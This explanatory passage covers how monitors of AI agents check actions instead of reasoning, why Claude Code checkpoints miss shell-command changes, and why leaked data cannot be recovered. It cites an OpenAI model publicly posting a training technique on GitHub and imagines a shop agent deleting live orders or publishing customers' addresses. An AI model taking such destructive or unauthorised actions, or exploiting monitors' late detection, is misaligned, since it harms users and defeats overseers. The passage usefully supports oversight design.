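A monitor can check an agent's actions instead of its reasoning, because the harness logs commands regardless of what the agent writes in its reasoning. But actions may reveal the agent's purpose too late. A monitor that sees an agent read the orders may not be able to tell that something is wrong until the agent sends them somewhere. If reasoning gives less warning, developers will have to rely more on sandboxes and other limits that apply before the agent acts.

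### What later review can't undo

Claude Code saves a copy of the code before each of the user's requests, so a developer can return to an earlier version. Anthropic warns that these copies cover edits made with the agent's editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. The same feature in its toolkit for building agents also leaves out files on remote machines. If the shop's agent breaks the cart with an ordinary edit, the developer can reverse it in seconds, but recovering orders that the agent deleted from the live database with a shell command will require a separate backup.

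A backup can't help once information has left the machine. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public GitHub post, but other people had already seen the technique. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. In that case, the only result was that competitors learned a faster way to train a small model. If the shop's agent publishes ten customers' orders, the owner can use the log to find out whom to warn, but can't make their addresses private again.
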